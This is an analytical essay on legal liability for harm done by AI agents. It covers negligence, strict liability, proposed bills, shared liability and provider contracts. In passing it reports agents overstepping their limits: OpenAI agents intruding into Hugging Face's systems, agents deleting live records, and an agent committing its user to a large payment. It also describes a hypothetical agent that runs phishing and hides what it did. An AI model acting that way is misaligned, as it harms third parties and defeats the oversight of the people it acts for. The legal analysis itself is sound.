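Ramakrishnan would keep developers under negligence but make it easier to prove. If an AI model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. This extends an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets jurors infer carelessness from an accident that does not usually happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. Many states already have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

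He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. Deleting live records during a small repair fits the second, but deleting too much after a vague request to tidy up might not. The false hotel bookings could fit it too, because the hotel's expectations count as well as the traveller's.

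The doctrine would also apply outside product liability because it does not depend on a sale. It would have been a crime for a person to break into Hugging Face's systems as OpenAI's agents did, so Hugging Face could have put its case to a jury without first proving which precaution OpenAI should have taken. A court might still refuse to compensate its repair and forensic costs, as purely financial loss, unless it also recognised a duty to prevent that kind of intrusion. Ramakrishnan suggests basing such a duty on the federal law against computer hacking.

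Victims may need expert help even when they have the developer's documents, because few people can explain those documents to a jury. Many independent testers of AI models used to work for the leading developers, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still own shares in those companies. Testing organisations also rely on developers for access to the models.

The care model gives a rough idea of how far the malfunction doctrine would narrow the gap between negligence and strict liability. Suppose again that 70 percent of victims recover under strict liability, but only 25 percent can prove negligence when a developer has skipped monitoring. Suppose also that the malfunction doctrine raises the 25 percent to 70, but leads juries to find against a careful developer in 20 percent of accidents. Dollar amounts are in millions.

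| Rule | Developer's care | Expected damages | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Strict liability | 2.5 | 1.75 | 4.25 |

The doctrine produces as much care as strict liability at a lower cost to the developer, but only if juries listen to the developer's defence. If half of victims recovered whether or not the developer had been careful, it would spend only $1 million, just as it would under strict liability with the same rate of recovery. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer must prove that it was not negligent. Airlines already bear this burden for large claims under the Montreal Convention, and California's risk-utility instruction comes close to it. Under the weaker version, the jury may infer negligence but does not have to.

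If victims didn't have to prove carelessness, their lawsuits could reveal less about developers' conduct. Victims who must prove it have to search a company's testing records and internal disputes, and what they find can damage its reputation or prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan accepts that the malfunction doctrine would weaken victims' incentive to investigate, but thinks enough would remain because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring larger awards. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. They have reason to pursue that allegation even if they could win without it. Ramakrishnan also objects to making people with strong claims pay extra legal costs so that the public can learn more.

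Strict liability would still give the developer more reason to limit how widely it deploys a risky agent, because in the example the developer pays $1.75 million of the $2.5 million in expected harm, compared with $0.5 million under the malfunction doctrine. Strict product liability has that effect only where courts apply something like the consumer expectations test. In a state that uses the risk-utility test, a developer with a reasonable design owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so replacing negligence with product liability would change little.

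## Liability without proof of fault or defect

Some accidents happen even when a developer has taken reasonable care and its product is not defective. General strict liability, the rule for blasting, would make the developer pay for those accidents too, and some scholars and legislators want to apply it to AI. They argue mainly that a fault rule does not cover some decisions that affect safety as much as precautions do.

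### What a fault rule overlooks

A careful developer can still cause a great deal of harm by releasing its agent widely. Economists distinguish a company's care level, which is how much it spends on precautions per unit of an activity, from its activity level, which is how much of the activity it does. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability, the driver pays for any accident along the way without anyone having to judge that choice, and so takes the longer route only if the view is worth the added risk.

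Suppose a developer could release its agent in five markets, such as travel booking and payroll. In each, efficient care costs $2.5 million and leaves $2.5 million of expected harm to strangers, as in the care model. Customers would pay the full value of the agent to them, which is $12 million, $9 million, $6 million, $4.5 million and $3 million. Under ordinary negligence the developer enters all five markets, because each brings in more than the $2.5 million cost of care. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, so each market costs it $5 million and it enters only the first three. Staying out of the other two is efficient, because the agent's total cost to society there exceeds its value.

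Courts do not currently extend a common carrier's heightened duty of care to strangers. If they did, and required $4 million of care under that duty, the developer would enter four markets and spend more on care in each.

A negligence rule also fails to encourage precautions that courts cannot observe, such as careful reading of a monitoring system's alerts. Suppose that assigning experienced staff to the alerts would cost $300,000 and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. A developer that already meets the negligence standard would not spend the money, because it would not be liable for the harm. Under strict liability it would, because the staff would save it $500,000 in damages. If only half of victims recovered damages, however, the staff would save it $250,000, less than they cost.

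Louisiana's version of the carrier rule might help, because the carrier must prove that it was not even slightly negligent. A developer under that rule would want records of how its staff handled alerts, although it is easier to record that someone opened an alert than that they thought about it.

Fault-based rules also leave a gap in the incentive to research safer methods. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established techniques. A court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to invent a better one. The heightened duty might require a developer to adopt a new method sooner, once it was practicable, but not to discover it.

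If the figures above are annual, a developer in three markets under strict liability expects to pay $7.5 million a year in damages. A $6 million research project that halved the accident risk would pay for itself in less than two years. Under negligence, the same project would save a careful developer nothing in damages, and its success might raise the standard of care that courts expect.

Strict liability still leaves research underfunded, because rivals can copy the results. If five similar companies used the new method, the industry would save $18.75 million a year, but the company that paid for the research would save only $3.75 million. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts this limit and suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that under certain conditions a no-fault scheme encourages safety innovation better than negligence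 does. He proposes a federal compensation system, modelled on workers' compensation, to replace state tort claims for the harms it covers.

### Can releasing an agent be negligent?

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far negligence law reaches. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers the same narrow questions about care that they ask drivers, and not whether the activity was worth its risk. Weil thinks a developer that did all the standard testing and training before a release would probably not be liable if someone then broke through the safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, even if the developer's engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

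In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil extends the argument to harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out, because none existed. If negligence requires a missing precaution, the developer wins and the victim bears the loss. The developer also has no legal reason to hold the model back until safety methods improve, which Weil thinks may be the responsible thing to do.

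Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be negligent without having omitted a precaution, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care in the business of developing models. He adds, citing several authorities, that a court could find the release unreasonable even if it considered the release an activity-level decision.

In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or not sell the drug at all. A company breaches the duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone". The case supports Ramakrishnan, because the court was willing to treat the sale itself as a breach. But the standard is hard to meet, because a coding agent that serves a million customers well and occasionally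 attacks a stranger's server is not too harmful for anyone to use. A developer could also argue that it could not have known about behaviour that science could not predict, although a court might answer that everyone knows agents sometimes misbehave in unexpected ways.

In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of an English cricket ground struck a woman on the road outside. She lost her case because balls had left the ground only about six times in some 30 years, and the judges thought a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk. Under strict liability, the club would have had to compensate her. Lord Reid also wrote that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all", and he refused to consider how difficult it would be to make the ground safer. By that reasoning, a developer whose AI agent posed a substantial risk could not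 defend itself by arguing that no precaution was available.

Ramakrishnan also cites the American Law Institute's second Restatement, under which courts weigh a risk against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct as well as of the way the defendant carried it out. The third Restatement is less helpful to him because it allows judges to rule that a manufacturer owes no duty when the only complaint is that it made the product at all.

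He expects judges to use that power sparingly against AI developers. Judges tolerate the ordinary risks of driving because society does, but no comparable custom permits a company to release a system that may behave dangerously. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They are unlikely to sympathise with a company that says it could not have predicted or prevented the harm, and they might add punitive damages.

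Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. In the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that the model had passed. If a jury believed OpenAI, the family would lose its negligence claim. OpenAI's answer is weak evidence about how courts would treat the defence Ramakrishnan looked for, since a company that can plausibly claim to have been careful has little need of it.

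Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can hold a developer liable for a reckless release. Weil's objection is stronger when an agent's value is closer to its cost to society. In the fourth market above, the agent is worth $4.5 million and costs society $5 million, so a jury would need good estimates of both to see that the release was unreasonable. Under strict liability, the developer compares the two itself, with better information. In the first market, where the agent is clearly worth releasing, negligence leaves strangers to bear $2.5 million of expected harm. A malfunction doctrine would help some of them get their cases to a jury, but a developer that proved it had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing.

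The heightened duty of common carriers may be less effective here than ordinary negligence. Illinois jurors ask whether a carrier took the highest care "consistent with the mode of conveyance used", so they take the decision to run that kind of service as given.

### Proving what better care would have changed

Weil also argues that even if a court finds that a developer tested its agent too little, the victim must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps by delaying the release. This is hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the agent caused the harm.

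Ramakrishnan answers that courts often ease this burden when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Some courts presume, for example, that a person hurt by a product that lacked a warning would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), staff at a Navy hospital prescribed a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

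These doctrines help victims who have already shown a lapse, so they do not solve Weil's problem of harm that occurs without one. Ramakrishnan also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that judges under strict liability might demand firmer proof that the AI system caused the harm, because they would have no evidence of carelessness to rely on. This would matter most where a chatbot may have influenced a vulnerable person or helped a criminal. It would matter less where an agent acts on its own, because its logs will usually record what it did.

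### Benefits that others receive

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its agent does, but customers pay only for the benefits they receive. Ramakrishnan, citing a 2008 article by the legal scholar Keith Hylton, considers this a powerful objection to the rule. It is especially strong for general-purpose models, whose many uses can benefit many people who never pay.

The table shows the net benefit to society in the five-market example, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that each market also brings $3 million of benefits to people who do not pay the developer.

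| Rule | Markets entered | Net benefit | Net benefit including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 5 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Heightened duty, standard of 4 | 4 | 8.3 | 20.3 |
| Strict liability | 3 | 12 | 21 |

When outsiders benefit, all five markets are worth entering, but only ordinary negligence leads the developer to enter them all. The rule works like a subsidy because the developer doesn't have to pay for $2.5 million of harm in each market, which happens to be close to the $3 million that outsiders gain. If outsiders gained nothing, the same subsidy would encourage releases that do more harm than good.

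Shavell and Weil both replied that governments should keep strict liability and pay for the outside benefits directly. In the example, a subsidy of $3 million per market would lead a strictly liable developer to enter all five, and victims would also receive compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could estimate the benefits of so general a technology. A grant to the company would also not fix its decisions about particular tasks. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves, it would have reason to make its model refuse questions about safe doses, however large the grant.

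Weil also argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers will invest heavily even when they pay for the harm. This is persuasive for the first three markets, where customers pay well over the full cost, but not for the fourth, where the agent is worth $7.5 million to society and the developer receives only $4.5 million of that.

Ramakrishnan makes an exception for clear malfunctions. He thinks making developers pay for these would suppress few benefits, because a clear malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that the definition of a malfunction matters. If a developer programs a car with the goal "do not crash", every crash could count as a malfunction because it departs from that goal, and the developer would pay a "perfection tax" for having added the safety measure.

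### Misuse and dangerous capabilities

A general rule of strict liability would also cover harm that someone else caused deliberately or carelessly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He also imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. He thinks no court would hold the original developer liable in either case unless it was also at fault. The developer could hardly foresee every use of a general model, so it would struggle to insure against them all.

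The usual reply is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave the rest to negligence. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which remain seriously risky however careful everyone is. Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it has this kind of remaining risk and is not in common use. Weil points out that few companies have the computing power to train the most powerful models. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers catch up.

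Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to their users, strictly liable. An Oregon court rejected such a claim against a gun maker in 1985 because the danger came from improper use. That reasoning fits a person who directs an agent to attack a company, but it fits much less well when the agent attacks on its own initiative, since nobody has misused it. Still, the law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

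It is also difficult to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An agent that can attack a power grid unaided probably qualifies, but one that finds flaws in complicated code may not, and security teams need that ability to protect their own systems. Ramakrishnan argues that judges could make this distinction only by weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already requires.

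Liability for attacks may also weaken defence. The economist Joshua Gans models an AI service that attackers and defenders both buy (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, 2026). In his model, liability raises the price for both sides, which can save resources they would otherwise spend attacking and defending. But targets who expect compensation defend themselves less, and attackers profit more. Gans finds that partial liability can be justified, but full liability never is, when a monopolist sells a worthwhile service and access to cybersecurity is fixed.

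The common carrier's heightened duty avoids most of these problems, but only because it protects passengers. If someone uses an agent to attack a stranger's systems, the stranger is not a passenger and could not rely on the duty.

### Investigating and reporting harm

Liability can discourage a developer from finding out what harm its agents do. Test results may help a victim prove causation, and they may support punitive damages by showing that the company knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because the companies hold much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

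Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness matters less, although it can still increase an award. Evidence that the agent caused the harm matters more, which gives careful developers a stronger reason to conceal incidents. Suppose an agent causes a stranger a $10 million loss, and the stranger has a 30 percent chance of tracing it without the developer's help. Under strict liability, reporting the incident raises the developer's expected payment from $3 million to $10 million. Under negligence, a developer that can prove it was careful owes nothing whether or not it reports, so it loses little by reporting. A careless developer has the same reason to stay quiet under both rules. Under the heightened duty of a common carrier, fewer developers could report with confidence, because even slight negligence would make them liable.

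The way a developer releases its model also affects what victims can prove. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs of what they do. If it publishes the weights, a victim may never learn which model an attacker used, which could tempt developers to publish. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence a court could treat the riskier form of release as evidence of carelessness, which partly offsets this temptation. Strict liability does not offset it in this way.

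OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face attack, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement when OpenAI made this disclosure, so OpenAI may have expected investigators to trace the attack anyway.

Legislatures could increase the damages for incidents that developers fail to report. In the example, a developer would gain by reporting only if the damages for an unreported incident exceeded about $33 million, more than three times the loss. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for failing to investigate or disclose harm, or for failing to hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such auditors. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants regulators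 or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

Strict liability, like the malfunction doctrine, could reduce what the public learns from lawsuits. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued for negligence on this ground in 2022. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study finding that private lawsuits help prompt car recalls through the investigation they involve, and other research suggesting that damage to reputation deters companies more than court awards do. Carrier law can also reduce what lawsuits reveal, since Brianna Mensing won against Uber without having to expose any carelessness by the company itself. As with the malfunction doctrine, the prospect of larger awards would still give some victims a reason to investigate.

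### Proposed laws

Rhode Island's *Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 8052), introduced on February 27, 2026, would impose a limited form of strict liability. A developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system caused an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it. The developer would not be liable if the user, or an intermediary that modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. The bill excludes defamation.

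Some wrongs depend on a person's state of mind, so the bill requires courts to presume that the system had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. The developer may rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

Weil helped design a similar, earlier Rhode Island bill. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. The user could not have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The developer would be liable under either bill. H 8052 would also cover an agent that deleted a company's live records during a small repair, because a human contractor who did that would probably be negligent. It would not cover this case if the company had been careless in giving the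 agent access.

The bill has two absolute defences. A developer owes nothing if its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if the model merely performed worse than the user expected without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. Both defences also apply to claims under existing law, so read literally, they could leave some victims worse off. For example, a developer that left out a cheap safeguard could defeat an ordinary negligence claim if its agent still performed as well as a careful human. The bill also uses the term "covered model" without defining it.

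The bill would apply oddly to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. Strict liability would apply if OpenAI had run its tests carefully, but if it had been careless, Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence instead. Hugging Face would therefore need to plead both claims, and would still have to show that the law covers its kind of loss.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, covers only very large harms, but it is much stricter about them. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

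- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over 12 months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months.

The bill would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of harm on this scale. The number of operations is in brackets so that each state can set its own. Users, deployers and cloud providers would be exempt unless they belong to the developer's corporate group, but they would remain liable under other laws. Developers could not force victims into arbitration or use contracts to pass the cost to their business customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

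The institute's case for the bill relies on the same imbalance of information that led courts to hold railways strictly liable for freight. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. Unlike H 8052, the model bill does not excuse developers when a user causes the harm deliberately. The institute says the bill should cover help in making a bioweapon, for example.

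The thresholds limit the bill's effect on everyday safety spending. A developer whose agents caused $900 million of property damage in a year, and none of the other listed harms, would owe nothing under it. Deaths and injuries are counted across all of a developer's models over a year, so wide deployment makes liability more likely and gives the largest developers some reason to limit their activity. Harm large enough to meet the thresholds could also exceed a developer's assets, which would weaken its incentive to prevent that harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, but would limit the amount and make the developer the only party liable.

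A bipartisan group of U.S. senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such liability would cover much of what H 8052 leaves out.

Other scholars would choose the rule according to the type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some applications and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. Logue would keep fault rules for financial and legal AI but add a heightened duty of care, duties of loyalty, and strict liability for failures of execution. A developer whose agent sent a client's money to the wrong account might then have to pay no matter how careful the developer had been, much as a railway pays for lost freight.

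## Who pays when developer, deployer and user all had a part

The rules compared so far mostly decide when a developer pays, but other people usually influence what an agent does too. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the case to ask how courts should divide such a loss. Heyneman had set the goal and left the agent running, but whoever built it had let it promise a large sum without asking him.

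### Why one payer is not enough

If only one party pays for harm, the others have little reason to be careful. Suppose travel agencies use a booking agent that, without precautions, would make false reservations costing hotels $8 million a year. The developer could halve the harm by spending $1.5 million to train the agent to recognise a failed booking instead of trying again. The agencies, as deployers, could halve it by capping reservations per trip, which would cost them $0.8 million in lost convenience. Each precaution halves whatever harm the other leaves, so the two together would leave $2 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

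| Who compensates the hotels | Developer trains the agent | Agencies cap reservations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Yes | No | 5.5 |
| Agencies only | No | Yes | 4.8 |
| Half each | No | Yes | 4.8 |
| Agencies if they set no cap, otherwise the developer | Yes | Yes | 4.3 |

An even split does not make the developer invest, because it would spend $1.5 million to save only $1 million, its half of the $2 million. Under the last rule, the agencies avoid liability by setting a cap, which leaves the developer liable for all the remaining harm.

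Ordinary negligence would lead both the developer and the deployer to take care if courts could judge the precautions of each. American law already allows some claims against deployers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two, one for carelessly choosing an agent and one for failing to supervise it. But as Weil argues, a court is unlikely to fault a developer for failing to invent a safer system.

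### Leaving the remainder with the manufacturer

The last rule in the table is a simple version of what *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) calls manufacturer residual liability. A negligent operator pays for an accident, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

The model assumes that a human operator has some control over the robot, even if this only means maintaining it and heeding its warnings. Courts can tell whether operators and victims took efficient care, and the manufacturer is a single company. Expected harm is

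wz · p(x, y) · L / r

where w and z measure how much the operator and the victim do, x and y are their levels of care, L is the loss from an accident and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Research divides the whole expression because a safer algorithm protects every use of the robot at once.

Suppose $1 million of research would leave $9 million of expected harm, and each doubling of research halves the harm. The best budget, which minimizes the total of research spending and harm, is then $3 million, leaving $3 million of harm. If people used the robot four times as much, the best budget would only double, to $6 million. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents would choose these budgets without a court having to work them out.

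Careful operators owe nothing under this rule, so they use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer charge a fee for each use, equal to the expected harm from that use. In the example, with three million uses a year, the fee would be $1. Many AI developers already charge by use, but their prices usually depend on how much text a model processes, which is a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

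The economists prefer to leave the remainder with manufacturers, who can pass it on to operators through prices. Operators could not easily reward a manufacturer for safety they cannot see. The rule also encourages manufacturers to record what operators do, so that they can prove an operator's negligence. A developer of AI agents often holds the logs already, and a deployer accused of carelessness would need access to them to defend itself.

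The rule's weakness is that the manufacturer pays nothing when the operator was negligent. This does not matter in the model, where every operator takes care because it costs less than liability. In practice, people approve an agent's requests without reading them. If careless operators accounted for three quarters of the harm in the example, the manufacturer would pay for only the other quarter and would halve its research budget to $1.5 million. No legal system has tried the rule, so there is no evidence of how often this would happen.

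Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that need no human at all, noting that for those robots the rule would become strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence against careless victims. An agent that runs overnight may still have an operator in their sense, because someone chose its permissions and spending limits, so the rule can apply to those choices even when nobody watches the agent work.

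### When a person can check the work

The University of Barcelona working paper *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky. Going ahead benefits the professional but harms strangers if conditions turn out to be bad. The AI system is sometimes reliable and otherwise guesses. The professional can pay to check its recommendation, which catches some of the guesses, and the developer can pay to make the system reliable more often. The model assumes that buyers cannot see how much the developer has invested.

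If the professional is liable, they check whenever checking is worth the effort, but the developer invests nothing because buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional risks only their reputation and may check too little. To protect that reputation, a professional may avoid a useful system because they know they would not check it.

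The better rule depends on how accurate the system already is. With the paper's illustrative figures, professional liability is better if the system is initially right between about 57 and 83 percent of the time. Below that range, nobody uses the system. Above it, developer liability is better, even though the professional stops checking. At about 83 percent, a liable developer would raise the system's accuracy to about 88 percent.

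De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the professional has checked. Professionals then check too much, partly to shift the blame. Once the system is good enough that they stop checking, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve it. Splitting the loss has the same drawback as in the booking example, because giving the professional a larger share weakens the developer's reason to invest. But if buyers could see how accurate the system was, they would pay more for a better one, and holding only the professional liable would be enough. Good independent testing could therefore weaken the case for developer liability.

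A human makes the final choice in every version of the model, so it does not describe an agent that makes payments or deletes things on its own. The nearest case is a system that nobody finds worth checking, where the developer should be liable. But the model leaves out permissions, and a deployer that never pays for harm has little reason to limit what an unsupervised agent can access. That is a reason to keep the operator liable for negligence, as Guerra and colleagues propose.

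### One claim for the whole route

Both models treat the developer as one company, but an agent may combine one company's AI model, another's application and outside tools from several more. A customer may not know which of them failed. Shippers had the same problem when several railways carried their freight, and in 1906 Congress responded with the Carmack Amendment, the law applied in the spoiled melons case.

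For road carriers, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* makes both the carrier that received the goods and the one that delivered them liable for loss anywhere on the route. The shipper can also sue the carrier that caused the loss. A receiving or delivering carrier that pays can recover the money, plus its reasonable legal costs, from the carrier on whose line the loss occurred. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport using other companies' trucks, counts as both the receiving and the delivering carrier.

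Suppose a dental practice buys a bookkeeping agent from a software company. The agent runs on a developer's model and pays suppliers through a third company's payment tool. It sends $80,000 to the wrong account. The software company resembles a freight forwarder. Under a similar rule, it would have to pay the practice if the practice showed that it had supplied the right account details and that the money went elsewhere. The software company could then recover the $80,000 and its legal costs from the payment tool's maker if it could show from its logs that the tool had mixed up two accounts, or from the developer if the model had misread an invoice.

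The companies would then need to find the step that went wrong. Yao suggests that courts use the agent's log to determine whether the user set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for that act, and whether it took a high-risk step without confirmation. The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing Heyneman's own goal, so the companies behind the agent might be liable for letting it make the commitment without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing.

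Freight changes hands at known points, where each carrier can inspect it. An agent may pass information between a model and its tools hundreds of times during one task, and a loss can occur when a tool passes on an ambiguous invoice and the model misreads it. If nobody could assign the fault, the software company would bear the loss. This would give it good reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but the developer would escape the unexplained losses that Guerra and colleagues want it to bear. Letting customers claim directly against the developer would prevent that, although a developer that supplies thousands of applications knows little about any one of them.

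The scheme also assumes that every company in the chain can pay, which compulsory insurance could help ensure. The scheme protects the owners of goods rather than strangers, so a version for agents would have to let the hotels claim too. Britain already has a similar arrangement for automated vehicles, in which an insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

### How contracts move the loss

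Agent providers use their contracts to leave most losses with customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them as closely as the task warrants. Users also connect outside apps at their own risk. Under terms like these, Heyneman would have had little chance of recovering the cost of the sponsorship from his provider. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* similarly cap the company's total liability at $1,000 where the law allows and require merchants to indemnify it against certain claims.

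Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave business customers to decide when a person should review the output, and disclaim responsibility for other companies' features. They limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows. A company that paid $30,000 a year and lost $400,000 when an agent deleted its records could recover at most $30,000, and might recover nothing because the terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost data.

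Freight carriers can limit their liability too. *Cargo Claim Liability of Domestic Motor Carriers and Freight Forwarders* (2025) notes that the parties can waive the Carmack rules in a written contract. But a company that moves household goods is liable for their full replacement value, up to the value declared, unless the customer gives up that protection in writing. Users of AI agents, by contrast, get limited protection by default and usually cannot buy more at a listed price.

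Gabison and Xian, citing the economist Ronald Coase, argue that companies should divide these risks by contract once courts and legislators have settled who is liable. This works if customers understand the risks they are accepting. In the Barcelona model, customers cannot see how accurate the system is, so a contract that leaves them with the loss removes the developer's reason to improve the system.

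Both providers accept one kind of liability by promising to defend business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a similar promise by Microsoft could attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement. OpenAI's promise lapses if the customer ignored relevant safety features, much like the rule that makes a developer liable only when the professional has checked. Neither provider's standard terms include a comparable promise about damage that agents do.

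These contracts do not bind strangers, so a hotel could still sue the developer. The developer might then try to recover the loss from its customer. Anthropic's business customers must cover outside claims related to the inputs they provide, and since an agent acts on its customer's inputs, Anthropic could argue that this includes most claims. The clause makes exceptions for Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breaches of the agreement, but does not mention ordinary carelessness. Courts are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence. If a court did read it that way, the deployer would bear the loss, and the developer in the booking example would have no reason to pay for the training.

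### Blaming the machine

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant that had won with this argument. Air Canada made a similar argument in a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

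Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude evidence about what the AI did. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and the fault of others. If the hotels sued, the developer, the agencies and the travellers could not argue that the booking agent acted alone, but they could still blame one another. The law also does not change what a victim has to prove.

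Under the foreseeability exception, a developer barred from arguing that its agent acted by itself could still make much of that argument by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Yao discusses Lior's answer to this problem, which is for courts to ask whether that general kind of misbehaviour was foreseeable. But Yao points out that this would establish only that the developer owed some care, and a court would still have to divide the loss among the developer, the deployer and the user.

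## Insolvency and insurance

Liability rules work by threatening a company with payment, but a company can lose no more than it has. A developer with $30 million in assets has no more reason to prevent a $100 million accident than a $30 million one. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility counts only the $100 million it could lose, so it may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

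### How assets change the choice of care

Under strict liability, a developer with assets y chooses the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, L)

where min(y, L) is the smaller of its assets and the loss. The efficient level of care in the earlier model, $2.5 million, included $1.5 million for live monitoring, which cut the risk of a $100 million accident from 5 to 2.5 percent. A developer worth $100 million saves $2.5 million in expected damages by monitoring, but one worth $40 million saves only $1 million, so it tests the agent and stops there.

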